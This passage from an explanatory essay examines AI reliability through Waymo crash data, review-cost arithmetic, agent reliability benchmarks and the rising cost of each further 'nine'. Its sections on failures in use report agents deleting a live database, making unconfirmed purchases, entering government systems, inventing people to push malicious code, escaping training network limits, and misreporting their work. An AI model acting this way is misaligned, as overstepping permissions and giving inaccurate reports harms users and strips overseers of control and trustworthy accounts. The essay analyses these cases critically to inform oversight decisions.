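| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The share of miles without an injury crash rises from 99.9996 to 99.9999 percent, a difference that no ordinary benchmark could detect. The gain is about three-quarters of a nine for injury crashes and 1.3 nines for serious-injury crashes. Waymo describes the serious-injury result as "20x fewer" crashes, but it is based on only three crashes, so the true factor could be from about 7 to 90.

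Waymo built the benchmark from state records of police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gave more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It could not adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

Waymo also raised the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32 percent that NHTSA estimates drivers never report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo did not adjust the human rates for crashes that caused serious injuries or set off airbags. It counted its own cars' crashes regardless of fault, but left out those in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked.

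Earlier peer-reviewed comparisons found similar reductions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two by Kusano and colleagues that used Waymo's data. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 80 percent below the human benchmark, and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55 percent below. Over 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

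### An independent count

Teoh and colleagues made their own comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, and have submitted it to a journal. Until June 2025, self-driving companies had to report even tiny bumps to NHTSA, whereas human drivers seldom report theirs to the police. To make the two sets of reports comparable, the researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police for only 22 percent of them.

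Of those crashes, 64 involved a driverless Waymo. That is 1.28 per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same regions. Waymo's rate is 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent. For crashes with injuries, it is 81 percent lower, with an interval of 68 to 89 percent. The judgments were subjective, but when the researchers were unsure, they counted the crash against Waymo.

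Estimates differ more on the human crash rate than on Waymo's. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's figure includes the correction for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive. Teoh and colleagues' figure covers the wider urban area and makes neither adjustment. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes there is 90 percent by its own benchmark and 76 percent by Teoh and colleagues', which uses data only up to 2024. For police-reportable crashes of all kinds, Teoh and colleagues found a 35 percent reduction in San Francisco. In Austin, they found Waymo's rate 3 percent higher than the human rate, but based on only two crashes.

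Waymo may have little left to gain by eliminating its own mistakes. Teoh and colleagues judged that its car was the main contributor to five of the 64 crashes, and possibly to five more. Preventing all ten would lower the crash rate by 16 percent, which is less than a tenth of a nine. Waymo's cars rear-end other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers do, but they are rear-ended only 40 percent less often. To gain another nine, Waymo would have to avoid most of the crashes that other people cause.

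### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' sample were in one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so they would have had about six over Waymo's 271.3 million. Waymo counts three crashes with a serious injury or a death, excluding any for which it still lacks a police report. Even if all three were fatal, that would be half the human number, but drivers with the average human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15 percent of the time.

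The reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, since both tend to come from violent impacts. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, and because they included only crashes that human drivers had caused, they could not reveal new kinds of fatal mistake that only a machine would make.

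### Why Tesla has no comparable figure

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Tesla is also testing driverless vehicles, but the IIHS comparison does not cover them. It ends in 2024, and it excludes every operator except Waymo because the others publish little or no mileage. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Ten crashes would be a poor record over one million miles and a good one over 20 million, so a count of Tesla's crashes alone does not show how safe its service is.

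Supervision also complicates the comparison, because when an employee in the car can take over, the crash rate measures the software and the employee together. That rate may be very low even if the software alone would crash every few hundred miles. Teoh and colleagues therefore counted only Waymo's driverless miles, and they recommend that companies report monthly mileage by location, separating supervised from driverless driving. Until Tesla publishes such figures, its record cannot show which side of the threshold its cars are on, and Waymo's success is not evidence about Tesla's cars either way.

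### The people behind the car

Some critics doubt that Waymo has removed the driver. When a car can't determine which lane to take, for example, it can stop and contact a remote worker, who may choose the lane or draw a path. Karpathy argues that companies have in a sense only moved the person somewhere passengers can't see, though he says he has no inside knowledge of Waymo's system.

Waymo replies that remote workers supply information in unusual situations and that an outside audit found its programme in line with industry practice. Either way, the crash record is valid for the whole service, including remote workers, but it is weaker evidence about the software alone. As with the checkers described earlier, some of the nines may come from people who correct the software's mistakes. Waymo's safety data do not include the number of requests for remote help per mile, so outsiders cannot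 calculate from them how much of the driver's work people still do. Federal crash reports do not fill this gap because they do not distinguish advising a car from steering it remotely.

Even so, a car can hand the work to a remote adviser only if it recognises that it needs help while it can still stop safely. Autoware's crash rate suggests that it lacked this skill.

### Familiar streets and empty seats

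Quartz (2026) reports another objection, that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The benchmarks compare the cars with people driving on similar roads, so the record is fair for those places but does not extend to others. Freeways account for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the regions Teoh and colleagues studied, but neither comparison includes them. The five areas also get hardly any snow.

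Restricting where a car drives can add nines. Waymo does this by choosing streets, much as a user who can pick out the easy tasks can give an AI agent much longer ones at 99 percent reliability. A company can then remove the driver in one district long before its software works everywhere. But each new kind of road or weather may bring a higher error rate, which the company then has to reduce before it can remove the driver there too. Accordingly, in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey considers the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

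Waymo's cars also carry fewer people who could be injured. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 cars were empty when they crashed, and 81 percent of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent of the crashes with people on board. Waymo answers that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. Empty cars therefore probably explain only a small part of the reduction in injury crashes.

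### The same mistake in every car

A fault in Waymo's software is present in every car that runs it, whereas a bad human driver endangers only the people nearby. Adding cars does not make the fleet safer in a situation that the software handles wrongly, just as adding votes does not help when every voter makes the same mistake. Such a fault can be hard to see in an average. One that arises once in 300 million miles had about a 40 percent chance of not appearing in Waymo's first 271.3 million.

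Rare situations come up sooner in a large fleet. Waymo's cars now drive about 4 million miles a week, so a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles would come up every two or three weeks. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet it about once in a thousand years. After a failure, the company can correct the software in all its cars, whereas human drivers mostly have to learn one at a time. Regulators can also order a recall, and NHTSA required crash reports mainly to find defects that call for one.

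A software correction must work without causing new faults. Waymo's figures combine many software versions because each version alone has driven too few miles to assess. The figures therefore cannot show that the latest version is as safe as the average, so Waymo tests each new version before release. Rare failures still reach the road. In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

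## When can an AI agent be left to work unattended?

An AI agent can work unattended once checking its output costs more than the errors that the checks would prevent. If p is the chance that an output is right, L is the cost of an error and c is the cost of a check, the operator should stop checking when

(1 − p) × L < c.

Suppose checking an output costs $5 and an error costs $10,000. At 99.9 percent accuracy, unchecked errors cost an average of $10 per output, so checking is worthwhile. At 99.99 percent, they cost an average of $1, so checking costs more than it saves.

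| Cost of an error | Accuracy at which a $5 check stops paying |
|---|---|
| $100 | 95% |
| $1,000 | 99.5% |
| $10,000 | 99.95% |
| $100,000 | 99.995% |

A small gain in accuracy can remove the need for a human checker when a larger earlier gain did not, as with the safety driver in a taxi. If each error costs $10,000, an operator who checks everything pays $5 per output whether the agent is 99 or 99.9 percent accurate, leaving aside the cost of repairs. At 99.99 percent, a further gain of only 0.09 percentage points, the operator can stop checking and pay an average of $1 per output for errors.

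### What the average leaves out

The rule assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch a share d of errors, a check prevents losses of d × (1 − p) × L. At 99.9 percent accuracy, a reviewer who catches half the errors saves $5 per output, which just covers the cost of the check. With less effective reviewers, the operator can therefore justify ending checks at a lower level of accuracy, even though the agent is no safer.

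Reviewers may also become less careful as the agent improves. Someone who approves 200 outputs a day would encounter an error about once a working week at 99.9 percent accuracy, and about once every ten weeks at 99.99 percent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily, as one of the human factors in AI failures.

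The rule also treats every error as equally costly. Suppose instead that one error in 1,000 costs $100 million and the rest cost $10,000 each. At 99.99 percent accuracy, the average loss is then $11 per output, including $10 from the rare disaster, and the $5 check is worth paying for again. The operator would probably not know this, because a record of 100,000 outputs would contain about ten errors, with a 99 percent chance that none was disastrous. Judging by that record, the operator would estimate the loss at $1 per output and stop checking.

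Even a correct average can lead to a bad decision. If the disaster costs $30 million, the average loss is $4 per output, so by the rule the operator should stop checking. A company that produces a million outputs a year would then save about $1 million a year on average, but each year it would have a nearly 10 percent chance of losing $30 million. A large company might accept that risk, but a small one might not survive the loss. An operator who counts only its own losses will also stop checking too early if customers or strangers bear some of the losses.

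### Standards for machines that nobody watches

Engineers in other fields have long had to decide how reliable a machine must be before it can run by itself. Computing companies set availability targets, which limit the share of time that a service may be down. Three nines of availability allow 8.8 hours of downtime a year, and five nines allow 5.3 minutes.

Makers of industrial safety equipment use the safety integrity levels of the international standard IEC 61508, which count only dangerous failures. At level 4, the strictest, a function that works continuously must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. A function that is seldom needed, such as an emergency shutdown valve, must fail less than once in 10,000 demands. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight,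 according to Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. (They put the level 4 limit at one in 100,000, which is the lower end of the standard's range for seldom-needed functions.)

All these targets count failures per hour or per demand. To compare an agent's accuracy per decision with them, an operator needs to know how many decisions the agent makes in an hour and what share of its errors is dangerous. An agent that makes 100 decisions an hour at 99.99 percent accuracy makes an error about every 100 hours. If one error in 1,000 is catastrophic, the agent causes a catastrophe about every 100,000 hours, 10,000 times as often as the aviation target allows. A thousand copies working around the clock would cause one about every four days.

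Availability is an even looser comparison. Users usually notice when a server goes down, but an agent that makes a mistake may carry on working, and the mistake may look like finished work.

The engineering standards also depend on knowing what counts as a failure and what conditions the machine will operate in. Rabanser and colleagues point out that neither is settled for agents. An agent may reach the right result in an unsafe way, nobody can list in advance all the websites and requests it will encounter, and the software around it keeps changing. Pan and colleagues add that operators rarely record an agent's hours of work or number of tool calls, so its failure rate is as hard to establish as Tesla's crash rate.

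### Fifteen models on twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and changes their bookings in a database. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

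| Dimension | Measures | What they capture |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used | Whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Whether accuracy holds up when conditions change |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results |
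| Safety | Compliance, severity of violations | Whether it breaks rules, and how much harm that does |

Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They made tools fail and renamed data fields. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. A language model then checked for safety violations, such as charging the wrong amount or skipping an identity check.

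Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but the overall reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all models, so an agent that could do a task often failed when it tried again. Agents chose similar types of action each time but in a different order. Most coped well with tool faults and changed data formats, yet many did worse when someone reworded the request.

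Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that when their stated confidence is 80 percent, they are right closer to 80 percent of the time. Discrimination, the ability to assign higher confidence to successes than to failures, improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

If an agent's confidence distinguishes well between its right and wrong outputs, an operator could save much of the cost of review. Suppose an agent is 99.9 percent accurate, each error again costs $10,000, and the tenth of its outputs that it is least sure of contains nine-tenths of its errors. Checking only that tenth costs 50 cents per output, averaged over all outputs, and leaves an expected loss of $1 per output. The total is $1.50, compared with $5 for checking everything and $10 for checking nothing.

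Rabanser and colleagues argue that high capability ensures reliability only when accuracy is perfect. Below that, two agents with the same accuracy can need different amounts of supervision. An operator can avoid giving an agent the tasks it always fails, but has to check everything done by an agent that fails on different tasks each time.

### Does the overall score measure reliability?

The overall score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an average would hide rare disasters. That is a good reason, but it means the trend in the overall score omits the dimension that matters most to someone about to stop checking an agent's work. It also omits a marked improvement, since recent models commit far fewer safety violations than older ones.

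The formula for outcome consistency explains part of the gap between accuracy and reliability. For a task on which the agent succeeds in a share p of its runs, the score is (2p − 1)². (An earlier preprint contained a mistake in this calculation, which the 2026 conference version corrects.)

| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

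Rabanser and colleagues deliberately measure consistency separately from accuracy, so an agent that always fails is as consistent as one that always succeeds. A model that improves from one success in five on every task to four in five quadruples its accuracy but becomes no more consistent, and a model that starts to solve tasks it used to fail every time becomes less consistent. Predictable failures are easier to plan around, but a score built this way can stay flat while agents become much more useful. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task, but part of the reason may be that smaller models fail more tasks every time.

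The other components have problems too. Two of the three robustness measures were near their maximum for most models, so they had little room to rise. This may be partly because the test of tool faults was mild. The researchers set a fault rate of 20 percent, but in their published pseudocode the testing software automatically retries a failed call up to three times. With those retries, only about 2 percent of calls would return an error to the agent.

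Predictability enters the average as the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between confidence and result. This score depends on accuracy, although the paper describes all twelve measures as independent of it. Suppose two agents can't tell their good answers from their bad ones, and each always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence. The agent that is right half the time scores 0.75, and the one that is right 90 percent of the time scores 0.91.

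The overall score would also show little of the progress from 99 to 99.99 percent. If an agent succeeded on every task with the same probability, its outcome consistency would be 0.96 at 99 percent, 0.996 at 99.9 percent and 0.9996 at 99.99 percent. The separate safety score has the same weakness, because it gives a high-severity violation only four times the weight of a low-severity one, whereas the disaster in the earlier example cost 10,000 times as much as an ordinary error.

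The low outcome consistency is still strong evidence against leaving these agents alone on such tasks, because an agent can score low only if it succeeds on some attempts at a task and fails on others. Ordinary use may be even less consistent, because the researchers removed one source of variation by setting the temperature to zero where the model allowed it. However, they used only one software setup per benchmark, and a better one might have made the agents more consistent.

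A more recent model shows the same unevenness. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, correctly answered 62.5 percent of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It got at least one of the five attempts wrong on every other question, so at least 7.5 percent of its answers were wrong. If checking an answer costs $5, skipping the check on questions this hard would save money only if an error cost less than about $67.

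### What has gone wrong in use

Operators have already let agents and chatbots act without review, sometimes with bad results. Rabanser and colleagues collect several cases. A New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay after it refused his claim. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

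These cases involve two kinds of failure. The two chatbots tried to answer a question and got it wrong, while the coding assistant and Operator did things they had no permission to do. Pan and colleagues similarly distinguish failures of a component, such as a wrong prediction, from failures of conduct, such as exceeding one's authority. We can't tell from these cases how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many similar tasks went well.

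An agent that is better at its task should make fewer accidental errors, but it won't necessarily take fewer unauthorised actions. For example, an agent might complete 99 percent of its tasks and stop at the rest because it lacks some permission. A more persistent version could find a way around the block in half of those cases, raising its success rate to 99.5 percent. A benchmark that measures only results would record an improvement, even though the agent now oversteps its authority in one task out of 200.

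The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described one such incident from June 2026, as reported in UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*. He said an OpenAI agent researching government health spending ran into obstacles, logged in to a reporting service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and then got into three more government systems. The Medicare service held only aggregated statistics, but the authorities complained that OpenAI took almost three months to tell them.

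UA.News also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs (8 percent) of cybersecurity tests on OpenAI and Anthropic agents. In one of the worst cases, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The institute noted that some tasks were difficult or impossible as set up, and that some agents responded by looking for a way outside the permitted limits. The rate is therefore a poor guide to ordinary office work, although tasks that can't be completed as set up are common there too.

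### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had improved at finishing tasks but become worse at respecting limits. OpenAI had planned to release it in October for complex work with less human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, it sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe.

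According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model was also less prone to stopping before a task is complete, which OpenAI calls laziness. Jain said it is difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within limits. Training an agent to persist may make it treat a missing permission as one more obstacle.

OpenAI's other recent models show no steady trend. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, the version before, as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misconduct in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, an improvement of about a third of a nine. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6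 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulated cybersecurity tests. An agent can evidently behave better on routine coding and worse in a setting that invites attacks, so a low rate of misconduct in one kind of work is weak evidence that it can be left unattended in another.

The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November 2026. In OpenAI's tests it was comparable to GPT-6 Astra in most respects but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, according to the company's safety documentation, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.1 Astra had also given inaccurate accounts of its actions. Inaccurate reports undermine the assumption of perfect review more directly than tired reviewers do. A person who reads only the agent's report will approve work that the agent has misdescribed, so the reviewer needs a record of the agent's actions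 that the agent did not write.

Operators also have to reconsider whether to check an agent's work with each new version. Pan and colleagues argue that operators should retest the affected parts of a system whenever its model, instructions or tools change, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply. An operator who had stopped checking GPT-6 Astra's work because of its good record could not have assumed that GPT-6.1 would be as reliable.

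### Making errors cheaper

Operators can satisfy the review rule by lowering the cost of an error rather than the error rate. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that must pass any refund above $500 to a supervisor. If an error can cost at most $500, a $5 check is no longer worth its cost once accuracy reaches 99 percent. For a $10,000 error, that threshold is 99.95 percent, so the limit reduces the accuracy required by 1.3 nines. Repeated errors could still add up, but a daily limit on refunds would cap the total lost each day.

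Such a limit works only if the agent can't get around it. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's job as carefully as a junior employee's, while restricting its access as if it were untrusted software. Separate software should enforce the limits, so that they hold even when the agent decides its task justifies an exception.

Monitoring an agent protects less than blocking it, because agents work faster than people respond. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline during training found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that OpenAI didn't stop the training run until about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils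 New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Cutting off access limits the harm an agent can do, whatever its error rate, but an agent that has to book flights or answer customers can't work without a connection.

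## Does each further nine cost more than the last?

If developers only make models larger, each further nine probably costs many times as much as the last. AI agents still seem to have become more reliable at a fairly steady pace, because developers have kept spending more and finding better methods, so the cost of each nine could be rising steeply even while progress is steady.

### The march of nines

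Andrej Karpathy gave the best-known estimate in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called self-driving "a march of nines" and said that "every single nine is the same amount of work". He thought, but wasn't sure, that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, which is one every 20 to 30 months. He didn't say whether "work" meant time, money or engineers' hours.

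In *The March of Nines*, a post on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly describes the claim that each nine takes the same amount of work as workplace folklore. He reports that some technologists think each nine takes ten times the time and money of the one before. For driving, he uses a claim between these two, that the next step will take as much as everything so far. He estimates that Waymo has spent about $25 billion and expects it to need at least another decade and another $25 billion.

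The claims differ enormously for a system that has two nines and needs five. In the table, the first nine costs one unit.

| Each nine costs | Cost of nines one to five | Spent to reach two nines | Cost of going from two to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| As much as all before it | 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 | 2 | 14 |
| Ten times the last | 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 11 | 11,100 |

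A developer that had spent $1 billion on its first two nines would need another $1.5 billion, $7 billion or about $1 trillion.

Neither Karpathy nor Kelly offers measurements, but Kelly says the cost rises because doing more of the same does not reach the next nine. A hosting company that wants to go from 99.9 to 99.99 percent uptime needs new levels of redundancy, new monitoring and new work habits.

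Tesla's experience may also be a poor guide to language models. Patel objected that much of the decade went into basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this they get without further work, and said they still have many gaps.

### What a power law implies

Researchers have measured what doing more of the same achieves. On many tasks the error rate falls as a power of training compute C, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model:

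error rate = A × C^(−α),

where A and α are constants fitted to the task. For a further nine, C^α has to grow tenfold, so compute has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/α).

| Exponent α | Compute for one more nine | Compute for three more nines | Compute to double the horizon length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 1 million times | 4 times |
| 0.36 | 600 times | 215 million times | 7 times |
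| 0.1 | 10 billion times | 10^30 times | 1,000 times |

If the error rate falls as a power of the work done, with an exponent of 1, each further nine takes ten times as much work as the last. With a lower exponent, the increase is more than tenfold. Each nine would take the same amount of work only if the error rate fell exponentially with work, which no power law does.

The last column is less daunting because horizon length is nearly inversely proportional to the error rate, so horizon length grows as C^α. A developer also pays for training once and can spread the cost over every use of the model, whereas voting requires extra computation at every step. The number of votes per step, however, grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

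### How fast errors fall in practice

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They found that accuracy Q follows

−ln Q = A / C^α,

after an adjustment for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Near 100 percent, −ln Q is almost equal to the error rate, so this becomes the power law above. The formula predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute, and on average it was off by two percentage points. That is good for predicting a benchmark score but no help in counting nines, since a forecast of 99 percent that may be two points off is compatible with anything from 97 percent to perfection.

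The exponent varies with the task, and the available estimates come from models well short of two nines or from unusual measures. *Pixel is All You Need* (Chu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained small models that read questions and write answers only as images. On text tasks, the error rate per step fell from 17.4 percent with 7.6 million parameters to 3.7 percent with 458 million. This gives an exponent of about 0.36 in parameters, not compute, so one more nine would take about 600 times as many parameters. If the same curve held to 99.99 percent, the model would need about six quadrillion parameters.

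Changing the training method improved these models much more than increasing their size alone. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a model with 130 million parameters on word problems from 23.7 to 84.6 percent, cutting errors to about a fifth. When Chu and colleagues instead used the same compute for more training with worked examples, accuracy reached at most 39.0 percent.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports compute exponents of about 0.38 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.58 on the harder MATH set. At those rates, a further nine would take about 430 times as much compute on GSM8K and 53 times as much on MATH. But in these results a problem counts as solved if any of 10,000 attempts is right, whereas a reliable model would be right on nearly every attempt.

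Exponents for training loss, the quantity that training minimises, are reported more often than exponents for the error rate, but can't be used in place of them. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026), one family of small image classifiers had a loss exponent of 0.84, about five times its error exponent. Using the loss exponent would suggest that each further nine takes 15 times as many parameters, when the error exponent implies roughly a million times as many.

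A plain power law also implies that errors can fall to zero. Krajewski and colleagues propose a variant with a ceiling below 100 percent, because some benchmark questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. If half a percent of the keys are wrong, no amount of compute will take a model that answers correctly past 99.5 percent. More compute may also fail to fix some errors for other reasons. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) tracks accuracy on individual questions about images as models get larger. Of the cases it classes as bound by a ceiling, 85 percent still had accuracy below 20 percent at the highest levels of compute.

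Users who pay for a more expensive model face similar uncertainty. *InfraBench* (2026) compares agents on 12 computer-infrastructure tasks, with three attempts at each. Grok 4.5 succeeded in 86.1 percent of attempts for $15.47 in total, and Claude Fable 5 in 91.7 percent for $57.82. Claude Fable 5 cost nearly four times as much and had 40 percent fewer failures, but the difference was only two failures, with 36 attempts per model. Gemini 3.5 Flash cost the most, $193.93, and did worse than the leading Claude models.

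### Too few mistakes to learn from

A model that rarely fails gives its developers little to train on. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If every attempt succeeds, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, explain that the strength of the training signal is proportional to

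√(p(1 − p)),

where p is the model's chance of solving the problem. The table applies this to groups of 16 attempts, the number they used.

| Chance of success | Attempts per failure | Groups of 16 with at least one failure | Signal, compared with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | practically all | 100% |
| 99% | 100 | 15% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1.6% | 6% |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 0.16% | 2% |

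Each further nine makes failures ten times rarer, so collecting the same number of them takes ten times as many attempts. This explains the tenfold claim, at least for the effort of finding mistakes.

The remaining failures may also have little in common. If ten kinds of situation cause the errors of a 99 percent accurate system equally often, each causes an error about once in 1,000 steps, and engineers can reach 99.9 percent by finding and fixing nine of them. If 1,000 kinds cause the errors equally often, each causes one about once in 100,000 steps, and engineers have to find and fix 900 for the same gain.

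This problem is acute in driving, where crashes are rare. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained Waymo models on 5.6 million miles of driving by human safety drivers (*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, 2025). Over that distance, American traffic as a whole averages only about 11 police-reported crashes, about three of them with injuries, and has about a 6 percent chance of a fatal one. The models' loss fell as a power law in compute, and their driving in simulation improved with it. But for a given amount of compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed correspondingly more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because models need more examples to learn the less common kinds of driving.

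*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) estimates that, starting from 8,192 hours of driving data, predicting a car's final position 1 percent more accurately would take about 4,000 more hours. A 3 percent improvement would take about 29,000 more, so the second and third percent together would take about 25,000. Progress on turns had already begun to level off. Accuracy here means closeness to the path a human driver took, but a car can take a different path without crashing.

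### Training on rare failures

Kim and colleagues found a way for a model to learn more from problems it almost always solves. They had a small reasoning model attempt each of 7,500 mathematics problems 128 times. It never failed on 2,455 and failed between one and seven times on another 2,147. For each of those 2,147, they cut off one failed attempt at the point from which the model would recover about half the time. They then trained the model to continue from there, so that it encountered failures often and learned to recover from them.

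The model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6 to 44.5 percent. Ordinary training on the same 2,147 problems raised it by only 0.1 points, and training on the same number of new, harder problems raised it by 3.4. Progress eventually stalled, but a second round with new failures brought further gains. The model also became somewhat more likely to abandon reasoning that had started correctly.

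So the failures of a nearly perfect model can still help improve it. But on the easiest benchmark, errors fell only from 16.5 to 13.4 percent, about a tenth of a nine. Finding failures would also take more attempts at higher accuracy. The researchers needed 960,000 attempts to sort their problems, and a model that was 99.99 percent accurate on every problem would need about 21 million to produce 2,147 failures.

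The checker that marks the attempts has to improve too. Suppose it catches every wrong answer but also rejects 1 percent of right ones. When the model is 90 percent accurate, 92 percent of the rejected answers are real mistakes. At 99 percent accuracy, only half are, and at 99.99 percent, only one in a hundred. Training would then mostly penalize correct answers. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) warns that near saturation, small checker errors can dominate the remaining signal and stop learning.

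*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports from arithmetic experiments that when a checker's errors follow a pattern, training can also settle at a lower accuracy or collapse, whereas earlier studies had suggested that checker errors only slow it down. A developer may therefore have to pay for a better checker before it can train the model to the next nine.

### A nine every year or two

The growth of AI agents' time horizons looks like evidence that each further nine is no harder to reach than the last. If an agent's hazard rate is constant, its horizon is inversely proportional to that rate, so a tenfold longer horizon means one more nine on any short task of fixed length. A tenfold increase takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, agents gain a nine about every 13 months. If it doubles every seven months, they gain one about every 23 months.

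The pace is slower if the hazard rate falls as tasks get longer, as it seems to in METR's data. The table uses the same three curves as the earlier estimates of the 99 percent horizon.

| Curve | Doublings per nine | Horizon doubles every 4 months | Horizon doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.6 | 3.8 | 15 months | 27 months |
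| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 5.5 | 22 months | 39 months |

On every curve, the nines come at regular intervals as long as the horizon keeps doubling at the same pace. This would fit Karpathy's claim if developers put in the same work every year, but they have greatly increased their spending on chips, data and staff.

Nines that arrive at regular intervals are equally consistent with a power law. Suppose α is 0.5, so that each nine takes a hundred times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) as the last. A developer could gain a nine every 23 months if its effective compute grew about elevenfold a year. If growth then slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the next nine would take more than 11 years. The effective compute needed for each nine would have been rising all along, but the rise would become visible only when investment stopped keeping up.

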